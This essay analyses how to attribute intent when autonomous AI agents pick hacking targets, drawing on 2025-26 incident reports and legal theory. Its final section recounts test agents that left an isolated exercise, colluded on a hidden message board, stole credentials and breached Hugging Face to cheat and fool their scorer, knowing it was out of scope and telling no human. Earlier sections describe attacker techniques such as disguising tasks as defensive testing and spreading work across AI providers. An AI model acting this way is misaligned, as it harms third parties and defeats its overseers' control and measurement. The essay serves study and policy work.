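# Attributing Intent When an AI Agent Chose the Target

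## Who meant it? The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to pursue a goal over many steps, with little or no human direction between them. In May 2026 a hacker in Zhuhai, China, sent such an agent a task through the messaging service Telegram. The agent searched for weakly protected servers, gave up on the first product it tried, switched to another and attacked machines whose owners the hacker had very likely never heard of.

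The attacks failed, and researchers know of them only because the agent exposed its own logs by mistake. Unit 42, the threat-research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published the case in July 2026. Its analysts recovered no human input after the opening task. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (UT Austin RSOC, 2026), from a university security centre in Texas, goes slightly further and says the operator sent one instruction and walked away. By November, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) had described several campaigns in which attackers deployed autonomous agents.

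Investigators of computer intrusions have always had trouble finding the attacker, but once they did, they could usually assume that the attacker had also chosen the victim. (Worms, which copy themselves to any machine they can infect, were an early exception, but a worm follows a rule that its author wrote.) That assumption fails when an agent selects its own targets. Police may identify the operator, the person or organisation that started the agent and gave it its task, and still not know whether anyone meant to harm the victim.

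### How an agent comes to pick a target

An agent of this kind has two parts. A large language model reads the task and the results so far and writes the next step. A surrounding program, which engineers call the scaffold or harness, carries out that step and feeds the result back to the model. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times.

Target selection is the step that determines which system, organisation or person is attacked. Nobody has to program it as a separate stage. Given an open task, the agent searches for reachable machines, ranks them, tries one and moves on if the response shows that the attempt failed. In the Zhuhai session, it compared ten families of software by how many installations were online and how serious and exploitable their known flaws were. It limited its second search to installations in China, but the reasons it wrote down, as far as Unit 42 quotes them,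 concern the number of installations and the odds of success, not who owned them.

*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes older intrusion tools as passive instruments of the operator's intent, because they do much the same thing on every run and their configuration fixes what they attack. A language model's output varies, so repeating the same task could lead to a different victim. Someone who neither built nor started the agent can also determine the victim, because models sometimes follow instructions hidden in the text they read. Happe and colleagues give the example of a website with hidden text instructing a visiting agent to attack a different website.

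### Four kinds of mandate

A mandate is the task and limits an operator gives an agent. Mandates differ in how far the operator has already narrowed the choice of victim.

At one end, the operator names the victim. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, which the company assesses to be sponsored by the Chinese state, that used Anthropic's model Claude against roughly 30 organisations. Human operators began each campaign by entering a target. The model then did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and people stepped in to approve the riskier stages. In one sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and its human supervisor for two to ten minutes. The share of work an agent does is therefore a poor guide to who chose the victim. The model did make smaller choices of target, since it worked out for itself which systems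 inside a network were worth reaching.

An operator may instead describe a class of victims, such as every reachable server in one country that runs a particular unpatched program. The Zhuhai hacker did something close to this by hand in separate campaigns, choosing products with known flaws and targeting machines that ran them. If an agent does this work, the operator chooses the criterion and the agent identifies the individual victims.

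A mandate may also specify only an objective. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) describes a hypothetical state that instructs an agent to "disrupt elections in country X". In this scenario, the agent finds the electoral commission and decides which of its servers matter most. It learns from stolen documents that the commission prints its polling rolls a week before the vote, so it strikes eight days before the vote. The state wanted disruption, but the agent chose the organisation, the machines and the date.

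In the most extreme case, the operator wants no victim. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on exercises it meant to keep isolated from the internet. The agents reached the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, largely to look for ways to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) refers to "dangerous actions that no human directed".

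Real mandates will not always fit just one of these points. An instruction to make money by breaking into companies sets an objective, but it also describes a very wide class of victims.

### The people in the chain

Several parties stand between a mandate and a victim, and they know different things. The operator knows the task, though perhaps not the target. The developer, the organisation that trained the underlying model, may see the requests if the agent reaches the model over the developer's own service. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests and led it to disable an account it linked to the Zhuhai hacker. But a developer can see a request without understanding its purpose. The group that Anthropic caught had split its attacks into small technical jobs that each looked legitimate alone, and had told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security firm.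 A developer that has released a model for anyone to download may see nothing.

A hosting company rents out the machines on which the agent runs or through which its attack passes. It may have the customer's name and traffic records without knowing the task. A state may be involved because its own agency runs the agent, because it directs a private group that does, or only because the servers are on its territory. Happe and colleagues add the people who write the scaffold, who may be volunteers publishing free software and who cannot control which model a user later uses with it.

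One organisation can have several of these roles. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI was both operator and developer, and the agents started on its research infrastructure.

### Three things called attribution

Specialists use "attribution" for three different findings. The Government of the Netherlands defined all three in *International law in cyberspace*, a paper for its parliament, and Chen, Coco and colleagues (2025) make much the same distinctions in *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*.

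| Finding | Who makes it | What it establishes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical attribution | Forensic investigators in companies and government agencies | Which machines, accounts and people an operation came from, and how certain that is | To supply the facts on which the other findings draw |
| Legal attribution | The victim state, and a court if the dispute reaches one | That the conduct counts, under international law, as the act of a given state | To hold that state responsible |
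| Political attribution | A government, as a matter of policy | That it holds a particular actor responsible, which may be another state or a private party, and says so in public or in private | To support a diplomatic or political response, not necessarily with legal consequences |

Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, observes that which kind of attribution matters depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. A network administrator who wants to shut out an intruder needs very little. A government that wants to take a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make the responsible state comply, needs legal attribution, and Chen and colleagues stress that a political accusation is not a substitute. The Dutch government holds that a state need not disclose its evidence when it attributes an operation, though it may later have to justify itself in court.

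One finding can also be made without the others. Unit 42 traced the Zhuhai campaign to a person with known aliases and a home city, which is good technical attribution, but described an opportunist rather than someone acting for the state. Anthropic called its intruders state-sponsored, but that is a company's assessment and has no legal effect by itself. A criminal verdict differs from both because it concerns the guilt of a person or company and usually requires proof of someone's state of mind.

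### Why intent matters differently in each field

Most crimes require a mental state (mens rea), such as intention, knowledge or recklessness. Software cannot stand trial, so a prosecutor has to show that a person had that state of mind. This is familiar work if the operator named the victim, but otherwise the prosecutor has to show that willingness to see someone harmed, or awareness of the risk, is enough for the offence charged.

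A state can often be responsible without any such proof. The governing text is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001 and which most states accept as customary law. Under these rules, a state is responsible for what its officials do in their official capacity, even when they exceed their orders. Chen and colleagues give the example of a military cyber officer who uses official infrastructure to disable another country's power grid without authorisation. The state is responsible, whatever the minister wanted. It would not be responsible under this rule if the officer had been stealing purely for private gain. For private groups, the state must generally have had effective control of the operation, which is much harder to show. Chen and colleagues warn that automated systems obscure the human agency on which state responsibility has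 traditionally rested.

Purpose can still matter, depending on which rule a state has broken. International law forbids states to intervene in each other's affairs by coercion, and the Netherlands reads this to mean that an intervention must aim to change the target state's behaviour. An agent that happens to enter a foreign ministry's network because the network was unsecured does not fit that description well, even if the agent belongs to an army.

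Diplomats and intelligence analysts work in the other direction, from the victim back to the attacker's purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity*, a survey of cyberattacks written for the US Congress, says that investigators combine technical evidence with analysis of, among other things, why the attacker chose a particular victim. *Six signals for threat attribution*, a practitioners' guide, lists the victim and the targeting intent among its six signals.

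The Zhuhai case shows how this reasoning can fail. In the manual campaigns, the hacker returned to a Malaysian government body over several days and took more care to hide, and Unit 42 reasonably inferred "higher intent" from that persistence. But the agent targeted machines in China, the hacker's own country. An analyst with only the agent's list of victims might well have looked for the hacker outside China.

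### Two starting views

Philosophers discussed a version of this problem before language-model agents existed. In 2007 Robert Sparrow argued that lethal autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. As Dubber and Lazar summarise his argument, using such a weapon violates a basic requirement of responsibility in war if no human can justly be held responsible for what it does and the weapon is not itself a moral agent.

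The same reasoning applies to intrusions. On the traditional account, as Happe and colleagues describe it, a responsible agent must act freely and must understand what it intends and what will follow. The operator did not know which organisation the agent would attack. The developer trained a general-purpose model. The scaffold's author may have built in sound safeguards, but a user may then have swapped in a newer model that gets round them in a way nobody could have anticipated. The agent selected the victim, but it is doubtful that software meets either condition. Each party has some excuse, which leaves the victim with nobody to blame. Sparrow himself concluded that deploying such weapons is wrong, so his argument does not excuse someone who deploys one anyway.

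The opposing view is that the agent is a tool, however elaborate, and the intent belongs to whoever used it. Someone who poisons a jar on a supermarket shelf means to harm whoever buys it, even without knowing the buyer's name. Happe and colleagues offer a related analogy from the law on principals and their agents. They argue that a user who delegates authority to the system remains responsible for its foreseeable actions, provided neither the model nor the tool contains hidden malicious instructions. Their ethical argument concerns security testers and excludes malicious hackers.

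For an operator who wanted victims and did not care which, the tool view seems clearly better. The gap argument requires that not knowing the victim's name removes the intent to harm, and it does not. The harder cases lie towards the other end of the scale, where the answer depends on what counts as "foreseeable". One can argue that a break-out was the sort of thing to expect, because OpenAI was running difficult hacking exercises on very capable models with reduced safeguards, but also that the company had put controls in place precisely to keep the agents off the internet. Even if the harm was foreseeable, that supports a charge of carelessness much more readily than a finding that anyone meant it.

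The philosopher Luciano Floridi has proposed a way around the gap that doesn't depend on intent. Under his distributed moral responsibility, everyone who contributed causally to an outcome is fully responsible by default, whatever they intended, though the default can be overridden. Happe and colleagues object that blaming a toolmaker for something no diligent person could have foreseen assigns blame retroactively. The proposal also wouldn't help a prosecutor much, because showing that someone contributed to an outcome doesn't establish their state of mind.

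## Attacks in which the operator left the choice of victim to the agent

Investigators have to establish who picked the victim before anyone can say what the operator intended. For the attacks of 2025 and 2026, almost all the evidence comes from incident reports by security companies and AI developers. In some of these cases a person typed in the targets, but in at least one the agent seems to have chosen both the software to attack and the machines that ran it.

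### Targets that people entered

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is the clearest case of humans choosing the targets, even though the model did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In its report on the group, which it labelled GTG-1002, Anthropic refers to "targets selected by human operators" and describes the model's part in the opening phase as minimal. The roughly 30 targets included large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries, which looks like a list somebody drew up for intelligence purposes. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions.

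People also approved later steps, namely the move from scouting a network to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to go deeper, and the final selection of data to take. In one database theft, the model worked for two to six hours and sorted what it found by intelligence value. A person then spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take. Anthropic calls the model's movement through the victims' networks between approvals "self-directed targeting".

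Anthropic knows this because the group used Claude through the company's own service. It estimated the model's share of the work from the volume and pace of requests, which peaked at several operations per second, too fast for a person. Its evidence on who chose the targets is incomplete because it could see only what the group did with Claude. It could see a target being entered, but not necessarily where the name came from. The group might have used other software, or another company's model, to help compile the list. That would not change much here, since operators still entered the targets and approved the attacks.

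Some later accounts are less clear on this point. *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*, by Irregular, a company that tests how AI systems behave in simulated attacks, says that people "set objectives and rough constraints" while the system handled the mechanics. Anthropic, which held the records, gives a more specific description in which the operator entered a target, and that is more than setting an objective.

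### A category of victims

On 25 September 2026, a single hacker launched AI agents against more than 1,200 websites and had no more work to do after that, according to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026). The agents broke into about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins. The models cost about $5,000 to run, or roughly $50 per successful breach.

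Deere and Cummins make sense as members of a category of targets, but they would be puzzling choices for a thief with a particular company in mind. EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026), which summarises the original Reuters story, says that the campaign focused on online stores. iTnews' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) reports that the stores were in Australia, Canada, the United States and Japan. Reuters could not determine whether the breaches led to data theft, so the hacker's purpose is also uncertain.

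A person or program had to turn "online stores" into 1,200 addresses. The research behind the story concerns Cairn, an open-source system that coordinates hacking agents. In *Inside Cairn*, a study by the security company NorForge, Snorre (2026) explains that a user gives Cairn a target and an objective, and the agents then look for a way in. By that description, Cairn starts work after someone has selected a target. The hacker may have pasted in a ready-made list of shops or had another program collect one. Either is consistent with the statement that the hacker had nothing more to do, because that statement covers only what happened after the launch.

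The agents breached about one in twelve of the 1,200 sites. Their success or failure determined which ones, but this is a weak kind of choice. The hacker presumably wanted to get into all of them, and whether a shop was breached probably depended on its defences.

An attacker can use Cairn to work through a long list of shops or to pursue one organisation that somebody picked in advance, so its use does not show how an attacker picks victims. Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, counts at least three attackers who used it, with persistent access and financial theft among their aims. Google's analysts have also seen it in activity against an aerospace organisation in the United States.

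### Victims the agents passed over

*BOSSAI*, a November 2026 report by the security company Acronis, describes a lone operator in Taiwan who ran 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The confirmed breaches were at universities and emergency services providers, and the operator took medical and other personal data. Other targets included banks, military systems, phone directories and gambling sites. Acronis could not identify any goal beyond breaking into as many organisations as possible, presumably for money.

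The operator had instructed BOSSAI's agents not to bother him, and they made some decisions that he would probably have disliked. They passed over a Honduran military base, and apparently other promising targets, because they judged them out of scope. In most of the other cases, the question is how an agent came to attack someone its operator had not named. BOSSAI's agents also spared organisations that the operator might have been glad to see attacked, so an organisation's absence from the list of victims is weak evidence of what he wanted.

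The phrase "out of scope" suggests that the agents were working within some limit. If the operator wrote that limit, the agents were following his orders and the omission does reflect his wishes. But the agents may have supplied it themselves. The operator's setup used open-source platforms for penetration testing, the authorised probing of a client's defences, and testers normally stay within limits agreed with the client. Acronis attributes the missed targets to excessive autonomy, which supports the view that the agents supplied the limit but doesn't prove it.

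Some of the choices may have been mistakes. Commercial models repeatedly refused to find or exploit weaknesses, and several asked for proof that the work was legal. The operator fell back on models running on his own hardware that had been altered to remove their refusals. These were less capable and made frequent errors. Acronis warns that agents working without restriction may drift from their assigned scope or make decisions that a human operator would not.

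### One instruction and 25,209 machines

The Zhuhai case gives the best view of an agent choosing a victim, because Unit 42 recovered a log of the 7 May 2026 session that includes reasons the agent wrote down as it worked. The hacker, who used the aliases knaithe and KnYuan, ran the Chinese model DeepSeek inside Hermes Agent, an open-source framework that he controlled over Telegram.

The agent began with Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and found 84 installations online. It identified one that ran a vulnerable version, but the settings on that machine blocked the attack. The agent then gave up on Langflow. It noted the small number of deployments, estimated the number it could exploit as "probably 0" and decided to look for flaws on a larger scale.

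After comparing the ten product families and searching the code-sharing site GitHub for recent attack code, sorted by popularity, the agent chose n8n, a program for automating office and technical workflows. It found 647,017 installations worldwide, 25,209 of them in China. The agent sampled about 100 addresses from the Chinese installations and contacted roughly 40 of them to check their versions. It tried to attack the three that ran vulnerable versions, and it also scanned more than 50 of the remaining addresses in the sample. None of the machines had the configuration that the attack needed, so the agent compromised nothing, and the recovered log ends there.

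The decisions that led from the opening task to those 40 machines had more than one source. The agent appears to have chosen n8n itself, since Unit 42 recovered no order to switch products and the log shows the agent comparing the alternatives. Unit 42 does not explain the restriction to China, which could have come from the agent, the opening task or the search tools the hacker had provided. Unit 42 thinks the hacker let the model reduce the targets to a sample, probably to save computing costs. The sample included about one in 250 Chinese n8n installations.

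But besides giving the agent an instruction, the hacker had written a procedure for searching the internet for exposed systems and had added other attack skills to the framework. He also maintained a service that gathered news of serious software flaws from 17 sources and used DeepSeek to pick out those that attackers could exploit. An agent with these tools was likely to target common software with a recently published flaw. He may never have thought of n8n, but he had largely determined what sort of product the agent would target.

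ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports a similar case from Google's analysts. A financially motivated attacker used an AI coding chatbot and "a simple prompt" to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login credentials in under six hours. The attacker also supplied prepared instruction files that served as playbooks. An investigator would need those files as well as the prompt to judge how much the operator left to the agent.

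UT Austin RSOC's statement that the operator "walked away" is also open to some doubt. Unit 42 says the agent was responding to a Telegram command when it started the file server that exposed its logs. The command looks like a further order from the operator, though it may belong to a different session. The log supports the view that nobody steered the agent from Langflow to n8n, but the operator may still have been watching.

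The hacker also carried out attacks by hand, which can be compared with those in which the agent chose the victims. In the manual attacks, he stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 machines belonging to other victims. He searched the stolen data for login cookies, which suggests he meant to take over accounts. Unit 42 described the autonomous campaigns as indiscriminate but saw "higher intent" in his attack on the Malaysian government body.

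The contrast is persuasive, but two things weaken it. First, the Malaysian attack worked, so the hacker had something to return to, while the agent's attempts all failed. He might have been as persistent with a Chinese company if the agent had got him inside. Second, effort is better evidence of interest when it comes from a person. Someone who spends several days on one organisation gives up other uses of that time, but for an autonomous attacker, as UT Austin RSOC observes, "the afternoon costs nothing". An agent that kept returning to one ministry for a week might only be following a rule to retry after a failure.

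An operator can use Hermes Agent without delegating this much. ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t* (2026), drawing on research by the security company SOCRadar, describes a French-speaking operator who used the same framework in November 2026 and whom SOCRadar calls BabidiGhost. Over nine days the operator typed 1,801 orders in plain language, and the agent attacked more than 50 targets, mostly in Belgium, France and Switzerland. The operator had so little skill that he could not find his own output files. As in the Zhuhai case, the agent did the technical work, but here a person gave it orders throughout.

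Even so, frequent orders do not prove that a person selected each victim. In a follow-up, SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) reports on a second server belonging to the same operator, whose agent took over 1,093 servers in four weeks, or nearly 40 a day, all running the same data-dashboard software. It is hard to believe that anyone considered each one individually. The operator probably chose or accepted that software as the target and took whatever machines the agent could reach.

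### A person or the newest flaw

Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, reports that attackers are moving from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent frameworks. Its main example is a system Google's analysts named exploit_agent. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, explains that the system continuously monitors widely used software for security updates. When an update appears, the system works out what flaw the update fixes, then writes and launches an attack.

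Data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in the media, entertainment and education sectors. Google concluded from Russian-language comments in the code that the attackers spoke Russian, but it did not name a group or a state.

The design suggests that the newest flaw determined the victims. Any organisation that is slow to install a software maker's published fix becomes a candidate, whether or not the operator has heard of it. One of the attackers' scripts also removed hidden access points that rival intruders had left on compromised machines, which fits competition for any vulnerable server better than interest in particular owners.

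Popular software runs all over the world, so a system that followed flaws alone ought to produce victims in many countries. The known victims were in three sectors in France, which looks more like the result of a filter. Someone may have limited the search to French sites or loaded a list of them. But the sites might instead have shared a product or a hosting company, or the server might have held the results of only one batch. Lazzaroni (2026), in *Google découvre une véritable usine à pirater pilotée par l'IA*, is suitably cautious and writes only that traces suggest the targeting of French sites.

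Google says that attackers used such tools to automate "vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop", but a person could have set a country filter weeks earlier without taking part in those technical steps. Lazzaroni describes human intervention in the system as limited, which suggests there was some. The most likely account is probably that a person set some outer boundary and the available flaws determined which sites inside it the system could enter. Investigators would need the configuration files, or the list of sites that the system scanned without success, to confirm this.

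### An attack seen from the victim's side

*Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in mid-September 2026 that an agent had probed a Spanish company for weaknesses and then gained access to files and data. An investigation was under way at the time. These events do not identify an operator, so there are no operator instructions to examine.

The operator may have named the company as a target, included it in a list of a thousand, or left the agent to find a target itself. The company's records could look much the same in all three cases, because a scan leaves traces on a server but not the reason the agent scanned it. Even proof that software carried out the attack would not show whether anyone had heard of the company beforehand.

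### Who writes the reports, and which logs survive

Most of these accounts come from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the shift to autonomous attacks alongside the company's defensive product. Unit 42 lists the Palo Alto Networks products that would help its customers. Anthropic sells Claude, the model that the intruders misused, and argues in its report that Claude's abilities make it crucial for defence. Reports of a "first" or "fully automated" attack also draw more attention than reports of a hacker using good scripts.

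That is a reason to discount the labels more than the details. Several of the reports include facts that make the attackers look less impressive. Unit 42 states that the agent in its report compromised nothing, and Acronis spends much of its summary on refusals and blunders. Anthropic says that Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. Others can also check machine counts and log extracts more easily than a word such as "indiscriminate".

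A bigger problem is that this evidence reached investigators through mistakes by attackers or their agents. Unit 42 got the Zhuhai logs because the agent made a mistake. BabidiGhost left a server's home directory open, and NorForge found more than 20 exposed Cairn control panels that it linked to probable malicious activity. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* reconstructs 66 operations over sixteen days from one exposed server. *Inside a PaperCut Attacker’s AI Toolkit* draws on agent instructions that another attacker, whose campaign had victims in more than 45 countries, left in open directories.

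Researchers therefore know most about careless operators. Operators who protect their servers may give their agents narrower mandates or much broader ones, and these cases cannot show which. Anthropic learned of GTG-1002 through its own service, which is possible only if the attacker uses a model that the developer hosts. The Hugging Face intrusion is another exception, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

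On exposed control panels, Snorre also found a considerable number of apparently legitimate security tests. A tester and a criminal may use the same software on similar targets; the difference is whether the owner agreed. An investigator who finds only the panel needs other evidence to infer whether the owner did.

Investigators cannot recover some instructions. The Zhuhai hacker had deleted a file listing hosts that he attacked in bulk, so Unit 42 does not know how many there were. He had also set OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to limit what it stored on his machine. Unit 42 found signs that he had used Codex on his attack code but recovered no conversations. Irregular points out that attackers can spread their work over several AI providers, so that no single company sees enough to reconstruct the operation. If a hacker discussed possible victims with one model and gave the resulting task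 to another, a human choice could look like the agent's own in the second model's log.

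## The Hugging Face intrusion: a victim no human chose

Nobody had told OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack with its own test. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, which record each agent's commands, the results and its written reasoning (the text a model produces while working through a task). Outside investigators eventually read about 1,300 transcripts, whereas Unit 42 had the log of one session to explain the Zhuhai attack. An earlier explanation of the motive for the Hugging Face attack, based on much thinner records, was probably wrong.

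### What OpenAI asked for

The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. Agents were told to use only that weakness and warned that other methods would fail, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They investigated for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, with help from the safety group Redwood Research. The agents were therefore authorized to attack only practice software inside the test.

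Many of the exercises were faulty. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August, the same day as METR's, says that no model has solved 198 of them. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. The software developer Simon Willison says these impossible tasks started all of the trouble. OpenAI's figures support him, since 93 percent of the exercises that agents discussed with each other were among the 198 unsolved ones. But an impossible exercise only explains why an agent would cheat, and an agent could have cheated without leaving OpenAI's systems.

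### From a faulty exercise to another company

Starting on 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending them to work in isolation. But the agents shared an internal store of software packages, and on 8 July some discovered they could leave each other messages there. One agent, which called itself PHASEONE10841, had an impossible exercise and posted a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using its message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 had joined and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

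On 9 July PHASEONE10841 noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face. It contained another model's attempts at CyberGym, a benchmark that shares many exercises with ExploitGym. The agent asked on the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. The next day a second agent found some exposed on the internet, and early on 11 July it found a way to make Hugging Face's servers disclose internal files. That afternoon a third agent ran commands on the servers, and others spread through the company's systems overnight.

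METR counts roughly 700 participating agents. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* breaks them down by day, with 7,677 on 11 July. The total includes the agents' preparations elsewhere, so not all of these actions took place inside Hugging Face.

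Many agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on the 13th. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials while dealing with the break-in.

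### How the agents settled on Hugging Face

The Zhuhai agent compared ten kinds of software before it picked one, but the published extracts don't show OpenAI's agents comparing possible victims. One agent noticed a dataset, another found credentials and a third got deeper access, and each step made the next more attractive.

Hugging Face was an obvious place for the agents to look because AI researchers publish datasets there. Agents in several of OpenAI's test runs inferred that it might hold material about their exercises. In May, an agent in an unrelated training run had searched the site for a missing file because it reasoned that its exercise might have come from there. The coordinator of much of the cheating, an agent with the same exercise as PHASEONE10841, hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the practice programs, which would let the agents swap in easier ones.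 METR could not find out why some agents believed this, and the agents that looked for a connection found none.

Most of the 700 agents joined after the target was set and others had shown that the attack worked. The share of agents on the board taking part rose from about 20 percent to more than 90 percent once one of them had confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. An investigator who read a few transcripts at random would mostly learn why agents joined, and might miss the small number that first turned to Hugging Face.

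Hugging Face said in its technical timeline that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets apparently connected to the two benchmarks (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). A thief or a spy would probably have taken more. But the agents also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud services, private network and internal messaging, which on their own would look much more like espionage.

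### Two accounts of the motive

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, gave no motive. From more than 17,000 recorded events, the company could tell that autonomous agents had attacked it, but not which model they ran on. It thought the model might be a commercial one that someone had tricked into ignoring its restrictions, or a freely available one with no restrictions. Both possibilities suggest a person who wanted a hacking tool. That was a reasonable guess for a victim to make, although no such person existed, and Hugging Face reported the attack to the police.

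By 27 July, Hugging Face knew about OpenAI's test and had better evidence. While stopping the attack, it had recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside machine they had used as a base. It matched these logs with its own and with answers the agents had submitted to the test, and concluded that the agents had tried to "steal the test solutions rather than solve the challenge".

METR's investigators also had a copy of the message board and the transcripts with the agents' written reasoning. These showed that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any exercise. But after reading the published paper on ExploitGym, they had concluded that the scorer, the program that marks each submission, would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Several of their projects aimed to fool or tamper with the scorer,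 and the agents hoped to find clues on Hugging Face about how it worked.

As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks, so their main reason for attacking Hugging Face was based on a mistake about their own test. Someone who knew how OpenAI had configured the scorer would have been especially unlikely to guess that reason from the server logs.

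METR measured the motives by having AI analysts label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have several aims.

| Aim found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
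| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When the AI analysts had to pick one main aim for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. The researchers did not have time to check these labels by hand. They also say the two aims were hard to separate, because records of earlier attempts might reveal both a solution and how the scorer had treated it.

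The sample is also weak evidence about who chose the victim, because all 100 agents in it joined after the first break-in. PHASEONE10841 wanted the CyberGym dataset because it might contain useful information, which fits either account. The agent that first ran commands on the servers hoped to find "prior agents' hidden logs for exact task", which sounds at least partly like a search for solutions. The evidence about the scorer is therefore strongest for the agents that joined later.

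OpenAI's report still says that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online" and treats the attack on Hugging Face as an attempt to steal them. METR's account is more convincing because it explains why agents that could already produce the flags kept going. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, writes that she too had expected to find a theft of answer keys before she joined the investigation. Finding solutions was a common aim, since 89 of the 100 agents showed some interest in solutions or earlier attempts, but OpenAI's report is wrong to treat it as the main one.

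On either account, the agents' aim conflicted with OpenAI's. The company wanted to measure how well its models could hack, and cheating would have spoiled the measurement. Researchers have begun to test by experiment the separate question of whether an aim in a model's written reasoning amounts to an intention.

### What the agents wrote about permission

The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing it. METR checked 10 to 30 transcripts and found none in which an agent had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the exercise.

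A few agents held back. METR quotes one that called the uploads to Hugging Face malicious and decided to avoid them. Another had a key that would have let it delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but left them alone because of the ethical risk, though it went on using stolen credentials. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the board first and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be social engineering. The agent that objected had itself found the stolen credentials and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

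None of the agents told a human. METR searched all the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered telling one, but none of them tried.

If a person had written such notes, they would be strong evidence of knowing wrongdoing. They are much weaker evidence of knowing wrongdoing by OpenAI, because they show only what the agents wrote, and nobody at the company was reading it at the time. Still, the notes make it hard to describe the attack as a misunderstanding of the instructions.

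### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

OpenAI's own state of mind depends on that of its employees. By OpenAI's account, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an earlier message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software store to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the run. After the store crashed on 4 July, staff found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They repaired it, blocked the weaknesses they knew about and restarted the hacking tests on 7 July.

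OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the significance of the message board. People at the company had the relevant information, but perhaps no one had all of it. The earlier alerts concerned agents misusing OpenAI's own systems and reaching the internet, which made a break-out foreseeable, but not an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

Training had also made such behaviour more likely. OpenAI trained the internal research model behind most of the attack to be persistent and to work with other agents. When OpenAI reviewed old records after the attack, it found that the model had begun to probe systems it was not supposed to touch more often during one of the training runs that contributed to it, partly because doing so had sometimes earned a reward. Because OpenAI discovered this only after the attack, it is poor evidence of what anyone knew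 in July. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products.

None of this suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack. California has since sued the company over it.

The attack was one of several similar episodes. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload at OpenAI had used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face, and one had set up a relay to the internet there. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material left by the earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to the software store. Wijk and colleagues add that improvised message boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. This makes it less likely that the communication, at least,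 resulted from a fault specific to one OpenAI model.

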